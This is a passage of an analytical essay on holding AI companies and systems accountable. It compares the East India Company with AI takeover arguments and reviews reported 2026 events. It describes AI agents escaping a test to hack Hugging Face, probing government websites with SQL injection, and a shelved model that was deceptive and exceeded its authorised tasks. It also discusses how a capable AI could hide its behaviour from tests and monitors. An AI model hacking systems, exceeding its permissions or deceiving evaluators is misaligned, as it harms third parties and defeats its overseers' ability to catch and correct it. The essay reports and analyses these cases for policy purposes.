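The worst failure of oversight came during the Bengal famine of 1769–70. The traditional estimate is about ten million deaths, roughly a third of the population, though some historians think the number was far lower. The Company kept collecting taxes, and in 1772 Hastings reported that revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine, because collectors had kept it up by force. Anyone in London who judged Bengal by its revenue would have thought it was doing well. The shareholders had little financial reason to ask further questions, and the starving had no vote in the Company or in Parliament.

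### How long control took to return

Counting from 1765, when the Company gained the right to tax Bengal, the British state took 93 years to replace it as India's ruler.

| Year | What changed | Years after 1765 |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act creates a governor-general and increases oversight | 8 |
| 1784 | Six government commissioners share control, and Parliament forbids wars of conquest | 19 |
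| 1788–95 | The House of Lords tries Hastings and acquits him | 23–30 |
| 1833 | The Company stops trading but continues to govern | 68 |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India | 93 |

Parliament got its first real opportunity to control the East India Company when the Company needed a bailout of £1.5 million by 1772. The prime minister, Lord North, demanded more oversight in return, but he avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's monopoly alone because it brought Indian wealth to Britain.

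About 40 per cent of Members of Parliament also owned shares in the Company, according to the historian William Dalrymple, whose argument is reported in Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*. In Bovens's terms, much of the forum was making money from the actor it was supposed to judge.

The trial of Hastings tested whether a Company official had to answer to Parliament. Asked whether Parliament had given him the powers he had used in the Indian city of Benares, Hastings replied, "I confess myself too little of a lawyer to pronounce." The philosopher and politician Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, answered that Hastings was claiming the power of the sovereign who was calling him to account. The Lords acquitted Hastings after seven years, but the trial publicised the Company's corruption and violence and made further regulation easier.

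In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. The British government feared that the Company's greed would lead to the loss of India, so it took over the Company's army and territory the following year. Dalrymple draws the lesson that "states can master corporations". This case supports him, but the British state had strong advantages. British courts could reach the Company's directors and much of its wealth, and the Company needed the state to renew its charter and bail it out. AI companies depend on governments in some of the same ways, but an AI system that had escaped its owners might not.

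The transfer also gave Indians no say in how Britain governed them. A minister in London now answered for India to a Parliament that Indians didn't elect. In terms of Grant and Keohane's distinction, those who had delegated power to the Company got it back, while those affected by that power still had no voice. India didn't become independent until 1947, 89 years after the transfer.

### Corporations and states as superhuman agents

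Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations as a reason to doubt that superhuman AI with goals would tend to seize control. A large company also pursues goals and can do things no individual could. If such agents tended to seize control, companies should have done so long ago, yet most obey the law most of the time.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that corporations are the wrong comparison, because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. The historical record of governments is less reassuring. Some societies have learned to restrain their governments with courts and elections, but others have suffered for decades under governments they couldn't remove.

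A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an online discussion of Grace's essay, replies differently, pointing out that companies consist of people, who can usually stop them from doing anything too objectionable. Large conspiracies also tend to leak, while an AI system might have no trouble coordinating with copies of itself.

The East India Company's history supports this reply. William Bolts, a merchant whom the company had expelled from Bengal, published an attack on it in 1772. Philip Francis, who had sat on Hastings's council, later helped Burke prepare the prosecution of Hastings. In 1857, soldiers in the company's army refused to obey orders. Hastings was acquitted, but he had to defend himself for seven years, and officials who expect a trial have a reason to be careful. A company run by AI systems, like an AI-enabled coup, might involve hardly anyone who could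 leak information, refuse orders or go to prison.

Human members don't always help, though. The soldiers who came to arrest Cortés ended up fighting for him.

The ability gap was also much smaller than in the AI argument. The Company's conduct was opaque, but once Burke had its records, he could understand them and explain them to the House of Lords. Grace's objection is therefore fairly strong against the claim that any powerful agent with goals will escape control, but much weaker against the claim that a superintelligence whose records nobody could follow, or a company that no longer needs employees, would escape it.

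### Cases chosen for their outcome

A search of history for small groups that conquered empires leaves out those that tried and failed. This *selection bias* makes success look more common than it was and the winners' qualities look more important. If nine in ten successful conquerors had steel armour and a bold plan, but so did nine in ten of those who failed, then the armour and the plan explain little about who succeeded.

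Dyck discusses two cases that would not appear on a list of successful takeovers. Pedro de Alvarado, a former captain of Cortés, had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés. In 1534 he led an expedition to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and he then found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.

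Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, which is unlikely to be luck. He had also predicted a third case before he found Afonso. This is good evidence that the Spanish and Portuguese had some advantage, but it doesn't show how often that advantage was enough. The three cases also share weapons, tactics and a period, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

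When someone at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate would be between 14 and 25 per cent. But many of those parties never met an empire, and other conquistadors succeeded on a smaller scale, so the rate depends heavily on which expeditions are counted. Kokotajlo's main claim does not depend on the rate, because he says only that such conquests are *occasionally* possible, and one clear case is enough to show that. Estimating the probability of AI takeover from these cases would require counting the failures as well.

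The East India Company is also a selected case. People remember it because it was extraordinary, and most trading companies never ruled anyone. Those who cite it as proof that states eventually win also know how it ended. The most extreme counterexample, a permanent takeover of the whole world, could not appear in the historical record because no free historians would be left to describe it.

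## How governments, courts and customers have checked AI companies

AI companies have met resistance much earlier in their history than the East India Company, which ruled India for 93 years before the British state replaced it. In 2026 the US government made one AI company withdraw its best models, a senator opened an investigation into another, and subscribers sued four. Few of these episodes included all three of Bovens's parts of accountability: disclosure, justification and consequences.

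### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to PPC Land, set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models before their release. Companies could give officials access up to 30 days in advance. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's term "de facto licensing" is fair, because a company that can't sell a model against the government's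 wishes needs something very like a licence.

This was probably the strongest action that any government took against an AI company in 2026. Officials could stop the models without understanding them because the company they gave the order to was subject to US law and able to switch the models off. The same order would have done little to stop a model that anyone could download, and nothing to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

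The public has much less information. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Voters know that the government can stop a model, but they have little way to judge whether it stops the right ones. An official could also use this power to favour one company over another.

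### A promise at the White House

The government can also press companies to go faster. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump warned AI companies they could face the state's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over any attempt at a slowdown.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord calls for both internal and external audits, and the White House was considering whether to make its terms binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). Basu summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

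The next morning the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, revealed that it had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the signing. A few days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the companies the FTC is investigating.

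An investigation by an agency with legal powers is a more serious check than a promise. But Austin quotes an FTC official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." An agency with that aim might well punish harm to consumers, but it is unlikely to ask whether the race should slow down. Many Members of Parliament had a similar conflict of interest over the East India Company because they owned its shares.

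OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. They have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, supervises it, and nobody would supervise the AI companies' version.

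### Agents that outsiders noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. Fortune (2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

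On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had visited two SEC sites and collected Census Bureau data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, accessed non-public information or changed anything, and said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. But The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such incidents.

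In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, researchers led by the nonprofit lab Transluce describe agents probing sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Two hacking attempts failed, one against the US Department of Education and the other against Library and Archives Canada. The researchers found no case of agents reaching information that wasn't already public.

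Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) describes the first attempt. On 17 June agents sent the department's site more than 200,000 requests, an average of over two a second across the day. They also tried *SQL injection*, in which an attacker enters a database command where the site expects ordinary data. The agents seem to have been looking for the answer to a question about school counsellors and racial bullying from a Google test of AI research skills. So they apparently tried to break in to complete a task, without needing any desire for power.

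Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. It doesn't confidently attribute either attempt to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those of OpenAI's agents elsewhere. Uncertain attribution is a more basic problem than slow disclosure, because nobody can demand an explanation without knowing whom to ask. Some of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive, whose page-saving feature the agents had used to send requests, and outsiders might have found none if the agents had hidden their activity.

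Members of Congress soon demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests, citing a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. A letter from 22 members went to Anthropic, whose agents had also broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, as Rozen reports in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, issued a statement on 9 September titled *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). The next day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

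OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It had also started to monitor its agents' tools and actions more closely, and had invited three outside researchers to examine the breach. But OpenAI set the terms of their review, which Fortune (2026) reports covered only about a week, gave them a few days on site, and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards. OpenAI also apparently chose not to disclose that its agents had run a message board on a German wiki. Outside researchers thought employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

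OpenAI disclosed a good deal and explained itself, though often only after outsiders had found something. By the end of September, the main consequences were embarrassment, tighter monitoring and several official inquiries.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI also restrained itself by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

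Giving up a planned release costs money, so the decision was more than a gesture. The company's own managers made it, so it fits the hierarchical mechanism in Grant and Keohane's list. The decision became public three days after the disclosure about government websites, during the Senate inquiries. Outside pressure may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

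The tests worked because the model behaved badly in them. A model that recognised the tests and hid its deception would probably have passed. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't by itself stop the company from using it.

Earlier events at OpenAI show how easily an internal check can fail. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes how the company's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Market accountability is supposed to work through threats like these, in which workers and investors say they will take their labour and money elsewhere, but here they used the threat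 to protect Altman from the board meant to oversee him.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Customers have also gone to court. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law protects customers from rivals who agree to supply less, and a slowdown would mean fewer or weaker models for the same subscription.

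Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House accord may give companies some protection, because it endorses regular meetings about safety standards. Austin thinks the administration could tolerate meetings it likes and threaten to prosecute companies over those that might slow AI down.

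The suit makes AI companies answer to their customers, but customers who want better chatbots soon may not want what the wider public wants. It also shows that competition law is strong when a judge can read what executives said about a slowdown and ask them what they meant. Pricing programs that keep prices high without exchanging messages leave a court much less evidence, even if they cost customers more.

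### Duties that Europe postponed

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These duties matter most for gradual displacement, because they cover decisions that firms and officials are already handing to software.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first duties had been due to apply six days later, on 2 August 2026, so companies gained 16 months. On METR's chart, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every four months. If that continued, it would grow 16-fold during the delay. This overstates the change in most high-risk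 systems, because many are much simpler than the leading models, but the law will still apply to a different technology from the one legislators wrote it for.

The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. Legislators seem to find it easier to act against one obviously harmful product than to impose general duties on a whole industry.

### What customers can punish

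American companies have shown that they can change suppliers. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance as the reasons.

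This is market accountability, because American AI companies have to improve or cut prices to win the business back. It also makes customers somewhat less dependent on suppliers, who can't withdraw or alter a model that a customer runs on its own computers. But none of the reasons in the report concerns how American companies behaved. When firms leave a supplier over price, they put no pressure on it to be more careful, and may push it to be less careful if care costs money. The committee chairs also consider the Chinese models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

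Customers have even less influence over systems that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. The company doesn't sell those systems, so customers can't stop buying them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that no subscriber had asked for, and Altman said the later review concerned agents' internet access "during training and evaluation".

A boycott could reduce the money available for a company's internal systems, but at first it might free computing power for them. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 40 per cent for its own research. If customers cut their use by a fifth, 12 per cent of the total becomes free. The company could then give its internal systems 52 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than before, until the lost revenue forced it to rent fewer chips. Investors might also cover the loss if they cared more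 about the research than about current sales.

Customers can object only to what they know about. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's internal progress, and unreleased models found the encryption weaknesses that the companies have kept secret.

Employees know the most about what happens inside AI companies. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and said publicly that the companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. ABC News reports that lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to his concerns when they questioned OpenAI. A researcher's resignation is a better check on internal systems than a customer's cancelled subscription, because the company loses labour it needs and the researcher can tell outsiders what is happening. This check will weaken if AI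 systems take over more of the research.

### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps the companies building it. The loudest warnings come from executives such as Altman, who say AI may threaten humanity while they race to build it. If the technology is inevitable and extremely dangerous, they can present themselves as reluctant guardians who need huge investment and few rules. Governments, meanwhile, neglect people whom algorithms already harm, such as Amazon warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but put its strongest obligations on the makers of very large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

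Other critics take the danger seriously and also attack the companies' power. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Austin objects that a few executives and officials decide such things in private.

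The White House accord partly supports O'Sullivan, since it was about superintelligence and left the companies to police themselves. But fear of AI escaping human control has also brought the companies more scrutiny. Hawley and the House Democrats wanted to know how OpenAI supervises its agents, which is an ordinary question about how a company runs its business. O'Sullivan also points to a long history of predictions that human-level AI was a couple of decades away. That history is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI systems have begun solving mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations. A warning may also be true even if a company profits from it.

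The same institutions are also needed to address both worries. Whether an executive or a machine is unaccountable, someone outside the company has to find out what happened inside it, understand the findings and impose a consequence. The breach at Hugging Face raised both worries, because agents went beyond what their developers intended and a company chose how much of the episode outsiders could review. Compulsory incident reports, auditors whom the company doesn't choose and legal protection for employees who speak out would help in either case.

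The two problems compete for money and attention, and O'Sullivan is right that time an inspector spends studying hypothetical systems is time not spent visiting a warehouse. Some remedies for one problem could make the other worse. For example, a strict licensing system might keep dangerous models off the market while protecting the few companies that could afford to comply.

### What the public wants

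Polls suggest that most Americans want stronger checks on AI companies than they have now. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that the country could put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

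If the same people answered both of the Journal's questions, at least 6 per cent wanted a pause but not immediate federal regulation. That combination is odd, because companies are unlikely to stop building data centres unless a government makes them. The answers may therefore reflect unease more than support for a particular law. They also don't show whether people would give up anything for a pause, or vote against a politician who opposed one.

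The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, which is fairly close to what the majority told the Journal. But ABC News reports that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have collapsed in Congress over the years, including a bipartisan bill on children's online safety. On this evidence, democratic accountability is failing somewhere between public opinion and legislation, and the failure can be explained without superintelligent AI.

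### Giving decisions away

People might also give up control on purpose. On 25 November Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, but both run competing businesses and had a reason to draw the contrast. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

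Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction between delegating a task and handing over power is clear for a single car but less so for public administration. Deciding one person's disability claim is a task, but deciding every claim in the country, and how to treat cases the rules didn't foresee, comes close to governing. A government could move from one to the other a few thousand claims at a time, without ever debating whether to hand over power.

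Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 trained examiners, stops hiring once AI decides the claims, and loses 8 per cent of its examiners each year. After ten years it has about 434 (1,000 × 0.92¹⁰), who may not have decided a claim in that time. Ministers could still have the legal right to return the work to people, but the agency would have too few trained examiners to do it.

The agency would also have no recent human decisions to compare with the AI's, so nobody could easily show that the system had got worse. A government that reversed the change would bear the recruitment costs and delays, while most of the benefit might go to its successors. Companies and armies would have another reason to hesitate, because any that took decisions back alone would be slower than their rivals. The House committee chairs expect that removing Chinese models from American companies will take years, even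 though the companies adopted them quite recently and could replace them with other AI. Replacing AI with people would presumably take longer.

An agency could keep some of its ability to reverse course by having people process a random tenth of claims. This would preserve their skills and let the agency keep comparing their work with the AI's, but it would cost money every year and look wasteful until the agency needed it.

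### Which checks need a weaker AI

The checks of 2025 and 2026 mostly targeted companies, and most would not be much harder to apply if a company's AI became more capable, as long as the company still controlled it.

| Check | What it achieved | What it needs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw two models | Anthropic complied for 19 days | Its owner can switch it off |
| Questions from Congress | Explanations from OpenAI, but no penalty by the end of September | Its owner knows what it did |
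| Search of public web records | Exposed agents on government sites | It leaves traces |
| OpenAI's own alignment tests | Stopped one release | It doesn't hide its behaviour in tests |
| Customers changing suppliers | Pressure on price and quality | It is for sale |
| White House accord | Promises of audits and oversight | Auditors can understand it |

The record is moderately encouraging about the risk that owners could use obedient AI to escape accountability, because the government was able to stop Anthropic when it wanted to. But the same government wants AI companies to go faster and keeps its own tests secret. Its power therefore protects only against owners it disapproves of, and would not help if officials and owners were working together.

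The evidence is less reassuring for an AI system with its own aims. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, yet they attacked another company for days before OpenAI realised. Outsiders found further activity largely because the agents were careless, and OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved where people could see it. Both discoveries depended on the AI being less capable than the people looking for problems, or at least not trying very hard to deceive them.

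None of these checks has done much about gradual displacement, and Europe has postponed the duties most relevant to it. The most effective check was the order to withdraw a model, but growing dependence on AI could weaken it. The United States managed without Anthropic's two models for 19 days in June. If its hospitals and armed forces had been unable to run without them, officials would have found the order much harder to give.
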